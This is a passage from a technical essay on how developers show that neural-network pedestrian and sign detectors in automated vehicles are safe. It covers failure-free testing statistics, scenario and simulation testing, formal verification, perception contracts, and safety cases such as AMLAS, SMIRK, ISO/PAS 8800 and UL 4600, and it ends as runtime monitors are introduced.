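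For the warning in the taxiing aircraft, the rule requires 15,000 approaches to a sign without a missed confirmation, which a determined developer could collect. For the pedestrian detector, with its target of 10⁻⁷, it requires 30 million encounters without a miss. At ten encounters an hour, that takes 3 million hours of driving, or almost three and a half years for 100 cars running day and night. A single miss raises the requirement to about 47 million encounters. Because the detector does not record the people it misses, a second, more accurate source must check every encounter.

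The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Driving to Safety* uses the American road death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour.

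That figure is the minimum because it assumes no deaths. By the same calculation, one death would raise it to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also found that answering harder questions would take more miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
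| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting this if true) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last kind of test takes more driving the closer the cars' safety is to that of human drivers. If the cars were only 5% better than people, comparing death rates would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries by test driving alone before release.

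The assumption of 100 cars is outdated. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, called the resulting estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Fleets have since grown. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, according to company figures compiled in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A distance that looked out of reach in 2016 is now within reach of one operator. However, these cars drove most of those miles with paying passengers, after somebody had decided to let them operate, whereas the RAND argument was about the evidence available before that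 decision.

### What has to stay the same

All these calculations rest on three assumptions: the trials represent later use, they are independent of one another, and the system does not change.

Representative sampling is difficult because an operational design domain usually lists conditions without their frequencies. It may permit rain, for example, without specifying whether rain should make up 2% or 20% of the encounters. The list may also be incomplete. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts can often state the range of a single quantity but can hardly foresee how several quantities interact, for instance when they depend on the weather. They propose building the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition becomes the centre of a small region, and a new condition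 counts as inside the domain if it is close enough to the recorded ones. This avoids relying on experts' foresight, but the domain can contain only conditions close to those already recorded.

Encounters are not independent when a fleet keeps meeting the same situation. A thousand encounters at one school crossing, with the same children at the same hour, therefore provide less evidence than a thousand spread over a country.

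The assumption that the software stays unchanged causes the most trouble in practice. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) notes that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come weekly. Suppose 1,000 cars drive around the clock and receive new software each week. At ten encounters an hour, each version accumulates about 1.7 million encounters before it is replaced. Even a week without failures supports only a bound of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times the target. Koopman also distrusts the human benchmark, because crash rates vary widely with circumstances and companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison.

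Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whose reply Jones quotes, agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a quick way to expose overconfidence. He argues that a claim that fails even when everything stays constant will certainly fail in reality. He recalls a commercial aviation example that he and Bev Littlewood published in 1993, in which the flying an aircraft does before certification added almost nothing to the case for a rate of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

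Strigini is also one of the authors who, with Zhao, tried to do better by counting the evidence that engineers have before the road test starts. In their method an assessor states only a limited belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the miss probability is at most 10⁻⁸". The mathematics then picks the most pessimistic distribution that fits this belief. For a test with no failures, that distribution puts the remaining 10% just above the target of 10⁻⁷. After n encounters without a miss, the odds that the detector meets the target are:

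odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × exp(n × (10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸))

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8.3 million encounters instead of 30 million. If the assessor starts from 50% confidence, the same formula gives about 33 million, and the prior belief has saved nothing. (Confidence here does mean a probability that the system meets the target, so the comparison with the rule of three is a loose one.)

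The saving therefore depends on having good reasons for confidence before anyone drives. Zhao and colleagues expect these to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. There are much weaker grounds for confidence in a trained detector. Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to software updates, but an assessor must then justify a belief about how the failure rates of the old and new versions are related.

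Car makers have looked for other ways to reduce the test driving. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, reviewed the approaches in the literature and found that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much test driving for level 3 cars as for today's level 2 systems. That much driving is feasible, but setting a level 3 target the way the standard sets one for emergency braking would require an infeasible distance. If car makers drive only the shorter distance, they need other evidence to support the safety claim.

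### Choosing the encounters: scenarios and situation coverage

Most developers put much of their effort into scenario-based testing, in which they construct difficult encounters instead of waiting for them to happen. They describe a scenario in plain language, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car", and convert it to a machine-readable form. Next they give each quantity a range, such as 30 to 50 km/h for the car's speed and 0.5 to 2 metres a second for the pedestrian's. Finally they pick exact values and run the test in a simulator, on a proving ground or on a road.

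The gain is largest for rare situations. In the illustration below, each kind of encounter has its own allowance, and the weighted sum of the allowances is just under 10⁻⁷.

| Kind of encounter | Share of all encounters | Allowed miss probability | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses in daylight | 95% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million |
| Adult crosses at night | 4.9% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million |
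| Person steps out between parked cars at night | 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |

Testers who stage the parked-car encounter need 300,000 runs. On the road, they would have to wait through about 300 million encounters of all kinds to see that many by chance. Daylight encounters still need 50 million tests, so careful selection does not reduce the total unless engineers have an independent reason to believe that daylight encounters are easy. The shares are also uncertain, and the table omits any kind of encounter that nobody thought of.

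Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testers have no established rule for when to stop. Ten quantities with ten values each give ten billion concrete scenarios, and covering a chosen fraction of them does not establish a crash probability. To estimate that probability, testers must weight each scenario's result by how often the scenario occurs in operation.

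Zhao and colleagues also question whether hunting for difficult cases always improves safety the most. They cite E. Adams's finding at IBM that over 60% of the faults in large software systems each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing many such faults may help less than removing one that appears every five years, and ordinary driving tends to reveal the frequent ones first. The argument is weaker for large fleets, because among 5,000 cars in constant use, such a rare fault would cause a failure about once a year. They conclude from their models that neither method is always better.

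Situation coverage makes the selection of tests systematic. Engineers divide the operating conditions into a grid and check that the tests reach every cell. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) builds five such grids for things that degrade a camera's picture, one each for manufacturing differences, ageing, usage, the environment and interactions with the rest of the car. A lens, for example, can be normal, slightly scratched or badly scratched. Without the impossible combinations, the grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells.

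Each cell then supplies the conditions for a requirement. One example, shortened, is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions under the cell's conditions. This is more precise than "detect pedestrians in bad conditions", and a reviewer can see from an empty cell what nobody has tested. But if any cell of one grid can occur together with any cell of the others, there are about 80 million combinations, not counting variations in the pedestrian or the street. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the question of which combinations matter most to future work. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and it omits some unusual effects, such as reflections that produce ghost objects.

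### Simulation and its credibility

Only a simulator can run tens of millions of encounters in a reasonable time, and it labels the data automatically. Its main weakness is its images. A detector responds to fine details of texture, light and sensor noise, so a rendered pedestrian may be easier or harder to recognise than a real one for reasons no human viewer would notice. Simulation is more reliable for testing the planning software alone, because that software needs a list of objects rather than images.

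Engineers usually check a simulator by recording a real run on a proving ground, rebuilding it in the simulator and comparing the results. Similar-looking pictures are a poor criterion. The detector's output is more informative, for instance the distance at which it first reports the person and the pictures in which it misses her. The comparison should include conditions in which the detector does badly, because agreement between two successful runs is little evidence that failures would also agree.

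The rule of three limits this check too. If 1,000 paired runs all agree, the rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. That is 30,000 times larger than a miss probability of 10⁻⁷, so thirty million simulated encounters without a miss do not establish that probability on the road. Simulated tests can find faults, and each fault that engineers confirm on a real road or track is solid evidence, but the tests are much weaker support for a very low failure rate. Zhao and colleagues report that rigorous methods for deriving risk from a simulator's fidelity are still lacking. They offer a first formal measure of how well risk estimates from synthetic data match those from real data.

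### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof looks like a way around the counting problem. A test examines one input at a time, while a proof can cover infinitely many. Formal verification of a network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The most common property is local robustness. Given a picture x₀ and a small number ε, the verifier tries to prove:

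for every picture x in which each pixel value differs from x₀ by at most ε, h(x) has the same class as h(x₀)

A successful proof shows that no combination of such changes can switch the label from "person" to "background". If the attempt fails, it may produce a counterexample that engineers can inspect.

The early landmark was Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017. They applied it to 45 experimental networks that compress the tables used by ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 internal units and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

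Once each internal unit is fixed as either passing its sum on or replacing it with zero, the whole network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try. Reluplex leaves the units undecided at first and splits one into its two cases only when the calculation requires it. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for instance, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed. They proved many of the properties they tried, found inputs that violated others and ran out of time on some.

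The size of the networks helped, but the meaning of their inputs helped more. Engineers could translate "straight ahead and approaching" into ranges for a few physical quantities, so the proof covered every case of that dangerous situation. They cannot do the same for "a person under an umbrella at dusk", because a picture consists of millions of brightness values and nobody can specify which combinations fit that description.

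Tools have since become much faster. By 2025 their yearly competition, VNN-COMP, included image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights and takes about 150,000 input numbers. But most of the properties that can be proved for images still concern only small changes to one given picture. A typical ε is one or a few levels on the 256-level brightness scale. When the woman in the street takes one step to the left, the pixels along her outline change by far more than that, so a proof for the first picture does not extend to the second. Verifiers can also handle some larger changes that can be described with a few numbers, such as a uniform change in brightness, but these proofs also start from one given picture.

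Local robustness proofs for 10,000 pictures show that the network is stable around those pictures, but not how it will behave on a new one. A stable network may also be wrong. For example, it may report an empty road for every small variation of a scene with a person in it. The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while the onboard computer rounds. Local robustness is useful evidence that the network can withstand sensor noise and deliberate manipulation of pixels, but it does not give the probability of a miss per encounter.

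### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start a proof from the controller rather than the network. They work out how large a perception error the rest of the car can tolerate, then prove that the car stays safe as long as the error remains within that bound. The bound is called a perception contract.

The car travelling at 14 metres a second has to start braking at least 21 metres before the pedestrian. A simple contract could require the controller to brake as soon as the reported distance is 25 metres or less, and perception never to overestimate the distance by more than 2.6 metres. A new picture arrives every tenth of a second, during which the car covers 1.4 metres, so the last picture before the braking point shows her between 21 and 22.4 metres away. The distance reported from that picture is at most 25 metres, so the car brakes in time. The proof uses only arithmetic and the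 laws of motion, and it holds for every network that stays within the error bound.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. Let x be the true state of the car and its surroundings, and let R be a set of safe states in which the controller should keep the car. The contract M assigns to each state the set M(x) of outputs that perception may produce there. It has to satisfy two conditions:

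- Conformance: for every state in R and every environment considered, the actual output of the perception component lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is again in R.

Engineers can prove correctness because the controller and the car's motion follow known equations. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work that used such contracts to verify a lane-keeping system and the automated landing of a drone. Conformance, however, is a claim about what a network reports in all kinds of weather and light, and researchers check it by comparing the network's outputs with the ground truth on sample data.

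The true state is unknown during a drive, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. They use a second neural network to estimate, from the perception output, the set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in that set. If the perception network reports a car 30 metres ahead in fog, and its earlier reports of 30 metres in fog came from true distances of 22 to 33 metres, the controller assumes 22.

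Miao and colleagues tested this correction in simulation on a cruise control that uses a camera to follow the lane and keep its distance. They took 45 scenarios, with varying weather and roads, in which the original system had violated a safety condition. With the correction, the car stayed safe in 33 of them (73%), and the scenarios took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of conformance, in which the true state lay outside the set that their method had inferred, so the guarantee did not apply.

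A contract still makes the empirical question much easier, because it fixes the permitted error in advance. Testers then only need to count violations instead of judging whether each error was dangerous. A contract can also show that some errors are harmless, such as reporting a person two metres closer than she is. But a missed detection is an unlimited error, so no bound on distance can cover it. A contract can allow for misses only by limiting how many images in a row the detector may miss. Showing that the detector exceeds this limit in at most one of ten million encounters again takes 30 million encounters without a violation, by the rule of three.

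## How is a safety case for a learned component built?

A developer cannot establish a miss rate of one in ten million encounters by tests alone, and proofs cover only narrow properties of a network. To get permission to operate, the developer has to combine both with facts about the route, the other sensors and the design process, and explain in a safety case why together they amount to acceptable safety. Nuclear, rail and air-traffic engineers wrote safety cases long before cars used neural networks, and some laws on automated cars now require one.

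### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters". Evidence is what the developer produces to support the claim, such as test reports, proofs or inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. This is seldom obvious, because a test report describes past encounters and the claim is about future ones. A claim holds only in a stated context, usually the operational design domain, and rests on assumptions that the case takes as given.

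Many engineers draw these elements in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard kind of diagram. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works. A claim appears as a goal, and engineers split it into smaller goals until they reach ones that a piece of evidence, called a solution, can settle. A strategy states how they split a goal. Contexts, assumptions and justifications stand beside the boxes they apply to. Written out as text, a small case for an imaginary campus shuttle might look like this:

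```
Goal G1: The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 encounters.
  Context C1: fenced campus road, daylight, dry weather, up to 20 km/h
  Assumption A1: 1 in 10,000 is the right limit for this shuttle
  Strategy S1: argue from failure-free testing
    Justification J1: the rule of three gives this bound at 95% confidence
    Goal G2: The detector missed nobody in 30,000 test encounters.
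      Solution Sn1: test report
    Goal G3: The test encounters resemble those on the campus road.
      Solution Sn2: comparison of test log and route recordings
    Goal G4: The shuttle runs the same software that the team tested.
      Solution Sn3: version records
```

The layout makes it easier to find what is missing. The rule of three requires independent encounters, but no goal states that the encounters were independent. If the same forty employees walked past the shuttle 750 times each, G2, G3 and G4 could all be true while G1 was false.

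A neat diagram can also hide a bad argument, because the people who draw it usually want the top claim to be accepted. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, and the work became a paperwork exercise. An independent adviser endorsed the safety case without checking it properly.

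One remedy is to make the team writing the case record the reasons it might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University built a method on this idea and classified defeaters by what they attack. For the shuttle, a report of a missed cyclist on the campus road would attack the claim G1. Finding that the people who labelled the recordings had missed the same dark-clothed pedestrians as the detector would attack the evidence Sn1. The defeater about the forty employees attacks the inference from the smaller goals to G1. The team must either remove each defeater with further evidence or leave it visible as an open doubt.

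The other common remedy is to use independent reviewers, who gain nothing from a favourable result. The example of the Nimrod adviser shows that formal independence is not enough. Reviewers also need the time and the raw data to look for defeaters themselves.

### The six stages of AMLAS

GSN does not specify which claims a learned component needs. In 2021, researchers at the University of York, several of whom also wrote the Paterson paper, published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for choosing these claims. Its six stages run alongside development, and each comes with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the developer to fill in. Reusing an old argument saves work but can be dangerous where the argument does not fit. Paterson and colleagues present explicit patterns as a way to reduce that danger.

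| Stage | What the team produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the component, the vehicle and the environment; the safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets those requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness, with a validation report | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the original ones |
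| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; separate development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team generated them | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | The team developed the model soundly, and it meets the requirements on the internal test data |
| 5. Model verification | Test results on the verification data, sometimes proofs | The model meets the requirements on inputs that played no part in development |
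| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about hardware and use; integration tests | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a camera system that detects stop signs on British roads. In scoping, the team derives the detector's requirements from those of the vehicle, much as in the previous section. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the pictures taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of pictures, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At ten pictures a second, a false-detection rate just under 1% would still produce a false sign about every ten seconds, so the decision to brake must depend on several detections.

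The team then has to express these requirements in terms that suit a network. The example uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines misses, false detections and how closely the predicted boxes fit the signs. The score must be at least 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Such a score can hide many misses. Paterson and colleagues expect the team to show that reaching 0.90 means meeting the original three requirements. They also list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

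In the data stage, the team checks that the data are relevant (they resemble what the vehicle's own camera will deliver), complete (they cover all the listed conditions), accurate (their labels are correct) and balanced (they contain enough examples of each class). The pictures in the example come from Germany and from a different camera, so the team removes signs that do not exist in Britain and argues that the cameras are comparable and have the same resolution. It also adds synthetic pictures to make up for a shortage of heavy rain.

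The objection that the data may not match operation is strongest here. A network can react to differences in colour or noise between two cameras with the same resolution, and synthetic rain contains only the effects that its makers reproduced. Pictures from the vehicle's own camera in real British rain would answer the objection most directly. The argument pattern cannot replace those pictures, but it requires the team to write down why it thinks the German pictures are good enough, so that a reviewer can disagree.

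Model learning produces many candidate networks. The team considers those that meet the requirements, chooses the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and records its reasons. People who did not develop the network then verify it on data in which difficult scenes, such as half-hidden signs in fog at dusk, are deliberately more common than in normal driving. This makes the test demanding, but it also means that the measured miss rate is not the miss rate on the road.

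Deployment may change the component again. In the example, the onboard computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that hardware. The claim must also stay true throughout the vehicle's use, so the team must monitor both the detector and the original safety analysis. Paterson and colleagues report a case from medicine in which the analysis proved incomplete. After an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer was introduced, its developers found a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system recognised a cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue.

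### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

The stop-sign example includes no test campaign. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is the most complete public source for a safety case with actual data and results. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a commercial driving simulator. A Swedish group of researchers and engineering companies built it so that they could write a safety case for it. They published the software, the 185 gigabytes of data and all 34 documents that AMLAS requires, and warned that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

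SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, not sitting or lying on the road.

When the radar detects an object, SMIRK calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution check tests whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules tests whether the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

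This design follows from the hazard analysis. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do nothing if SMIRK brakes hard for no reason, so Borg and colleagues gave much weight to preventing false alarms.

**Data.** The team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue: three women and three men in different clothes, a child, and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in 616 scripted scenes with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928 scenes. Another 100 scenes showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, to test whether SMIRK would brake for objects that are not people. The simulator labelled every picture automatically.

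The team used different figures for training and verification. The network learned from two men, one woman and the cylinder. The verification data contained another woman, the child, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. This separation is a strength because a network cannot pass by memorising a figure, but it also means that the 208,884 verification pictures show only three people.

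**Detector and out-of-distribution check.** The detector is YOLOv5s, a freely available network with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, which the team trained from scratch. It accepts detections that score at least 0.448. The out-of-distribution check uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. It rebuilds familiar pictures much more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so SMIRK rejects a detection when the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original. SMIRK then ignores the rejected object for the rest of the encounter.

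The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or thick fog, but a cone on the road changed the image too little to stand out. The final version checks only the area around the detected object, and only if the object is at least 10 metres away, because results at close range were unreliable.

Engineers who had not developed the network ran it on the verification data. The table compares the results for the detector alone with those for the detector plus the out-of-distribution check.

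| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per picture, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

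The position of a detected pedestrian also had to be correct to within 50 centimetres, and the largest error was 12.8 centimetres. The system had to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with geometric shapes, and repeated them all with small random changes. SMIRK started braking at the earliest possible moment in each of the 25 encounters and never braked for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost full speed, because the person was too close when the encounter began. Both runs counted as passes because the criterion was whether SMIRK braked. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements and that they had shown how to provide sufficient evidence for its safety within the ODD.

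### Looking for defeaters in SMIRK

Because the group published everything, an outsider can test that conclusion. The last row of the table shows one defeater. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-picture runs, but the testers applied a limit of 3%, and the complete system missed two or more in 2.3% of runs. The detector alone would have met the 1% limit, but it produced too many false detections, so neither version met all the written requirements.

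Borg and colleagues have a fair answer to part of this. About half of the detector's 330 false detections were children whose predicted box fitted badly. Braking would have been right in those cases, so a false detection in the test statistics is not always a false alarm on the road. Their answer does not address the runs of pictures with missed detections.

A more serious defeater is that most of the missed pedestrians are the same figure. Within 80 metres, the out-of-distribution check reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All of the additional misses were within 50 metres, and about 92% were pictures of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Every figure went through the same scenes, so he should appear in roughly 30,000 of the near pictures, which means SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9% of them. That is above the 7%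 limit, which SMIRK met only on average across the three figures. The check probably treated him as an anomaly because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. Borg and colleagues looked closely at the child, whom they called the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK met the requirements there.

SMIRK braked in the eight system tests with the worker. But a single rejection switches off braking for the rest of an encounter, so even a modest share of rejected pictures matters. A safety measure against one hazard made the other worse for a particular kind of person. This may be an acceptable trade with an attentive driver, but it would not be in a car without one.

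The numerical limits are another weak point. The top claim is that the component satisfies its requirements, and the case assumes they are correct. The team adapted most of them from earlier research on pedestrian detection, and took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance before checking in tests that it suited SMIRK. Nobody derived them from an acceptable number of accidents. The system tests could not supply such a figure either, because even if the fifty encounters with pedestrians were a random sample, the rule of three would only put the rate of failures to brake below about 6%.

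Borg and colleagues discuss further limits. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated landscape hardly varies, and it contains only what the scripts put there, so the network has encountered almost none of the things it might mistake for a person in real camera images. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. In earlier work, some of the researchers ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results. The industrial partners feared liability, and the group largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what, which makes it harder to judge how independent each check was.

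Despite these problems, SMIRK's safety case is unusually honest, and its format made the problems possible to find. However, it took a long document to cover one pedestrian in a green field, and that document still contained a mismatch between a requirement and its test.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of car makers

AMLAS is voluntary guidance from a university. In December 2024, ISO published an international document on the subject for car makers, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers road vehicles and artificial intelligence. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full ISO standard and appears sooner.) *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through much of the document. Hawkins also helped develop AMLAS and uses the same stop-sign example, so the close fit between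 the two approaches in his account doesn't independently confirm either.

ISO/PAS 8800 connects a learned component to the existing car standards. It covers errors that come from the limits of the trained model, while ISO 26262 still governs hardware faults and ordinary programming errors. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define the input space both by the outside world, essentially the ODD, and by the data that reach the network, such as image size and resolution. An image can meet one definition but not the other, for example when a damaged camera films an ordinary street. In Hawkins's example, a check before the network may reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe reaction in the vehicle.

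Developers must also analyse the dataset as a possible source of danger. They ask what could be missing or wrong in it, why, and which safety requirement each flaw could violate, and then they specify countermeasures. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 pictures of 43 classes of sign. His six environmental features have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every viable one. Showing each class once in every combination would take over 74,000 pictures. Some combinations cannot occur, and synthetic pictures fill certain gaps, but completeness is hard to achieve even with six features.

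Developers must also report the component's known weaknesses to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. Hawkins tests several networks with increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the selected network scores above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. If the vehicle may meet thicker fog, its engineers can narrow the ODD or add another safeguard. The same test is meant to help show that the detector is no worse in fog than a competent driver, which also requires measuring how well people recognise signs in comparable fog.

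For test design, the specification refers back to the methods of ISO 26262, which include dividing inputs into classes. Engineers can define such classes for scenes, though hardly for pixels. The SMIRK team defined them by the pedestrian's distance, speed, direction and type. The team then reduced the 2,430 possible combinations to 25 tests, which were meant to include every pair of values at least once. These tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a construction worker who is far away and crosses at a right angle.

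### UL 4600 and the weaknesses nobody listed

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should trace safety requirements to known causes of failure, and much of the research literature takes the same approach. A typical argument lists the weaknesses of neural networks, such as unfamiliar inputs, bad labels or unstable outputs, and names a countermeasure for each. Even a long list gives no upper bound on the risk from weaknesses it omits. For example, the SMIRK team listed unfamiliar objects as a danger and built a countermeasure, but had not listed the danger that the countermeasure would reject a construction worker.

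The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, in 2020. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, whose doubts about mileage statistics appeared in the previous section. The standard requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including maintenance, the developer's safety culture and the learned components, but sets no numerical limit on risk and prescribes no particular test.

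Before release, the developer has to consider long lists of hazards and common mistakes and, for many of the items, either address them in the safety case or explain why they do not apply. The lists pass on lessons from earlier failures, which is most helpful to developers new to the field. An independent assessor must also examine the case, and can look for hazards and mistakes missing from the lists.

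After release, developers have to keep checking whether the claims in the safety case are true. UL 4600 does this with safety performance indicators, each of which combines a claim, a quantity measured in operation, and a threshold beyond which the claim counts as false. For example, a company could compare the stop-sign detector's output with a map of known signs and set the threshold at one missed sign in 10,000. If the cars miss more than that, the claim counts as false even if no accident has happened.

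An indicator of this kind is the best available way to detect a weakness that nobody listed, because it measures the effect without requiring knowledge of the cause. If cars began to miss signs behind a new type of roadside barrier, the rate of missed signs would rise even if nobody had thought of barriers. But missed pedestrians are much harder to count than missed stop signs, because a map can't show where pedestrians will be. A rare failure may also take many months to push the rate past a threshold. And because the indicator relies on data from vehicles already on the road, it can support a decision to keep operating them, but the first release still depends on the arguments made beforehand.

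### How much confidence an argument deserves

Even if a reader finds no defeater, multiplying the probabilities of the supporting claims is not a reliable way to calculate confidence in the top claim. If an assessor gives each of ten claims a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but only if the claims are independent. In a real case they are not. A flaw in the simulator, for example, would weaken the data, verification and deployment claims together. The 95% is also the assessor's opinion, although the calculation makes it look like a measurement.

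In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that the proposed methods can give implausible results. They also found that the methods' inventors had mostly supported them with illustrative examples instead of experiments. Goodenough and his colleagues avoid probabilities and report how many of the identified defeaters have been eliminated, for instance seven out of nine. Readers can see where the doubts are, but the score is easy to inflate because the people writing the safety case can add trivial doubts and remove them.

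Simon Burton, a researcher in the safety of automated systems, argued in 2026 for an iterative account of assurance uncertainty. With this approach, a team can look for the largest remaining doubt, find its source, gather evidence to reduce it, and revise the argument or the system, rather than settle on one confidence figure at release. For SMIRK, the next round would start with the construction worker. The team could add people in work clothes to the training data, test the network on others not in its training data, and reconsider the rule that one rejection lasts for the whole encounter. If misses remained high, the team could narrow the ODD to exclude roadworks.

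This suits learned components, whose data and software change often, and it matches how AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 expect teams to return to earlier stages. The team also needs to set a limit in advance, because it can keep reducing its doubts until the budget runs out and still have a detector that misses too many people. In that case, the safety case should end with a decision not to deploy.

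## Can monitors, extra sensors or people make up for an unproven network?

A developer who cannot show that a network is reliable enough can design the vehicle so that less depends on it. A small conventional program, a second sensor or a person must then catch the network's errors. This helps only if the safeguard detects the error in time and the vehicle can then respond safely.

### What runtime monitors look for

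A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a component during operation and triggers a safe reaction when there is reason to distrust the component's output. Perception monitors use four main kinds of evidence.

- **Operating conditions.** An ODD check compares measurements such as speed, position and rainfall with the limits of the operational design domain. It consists of ordinary rules, so engineers can verify it conventionally. It can't help with a person under an umbrella at dusk if dusk and drizzle are within the limits.
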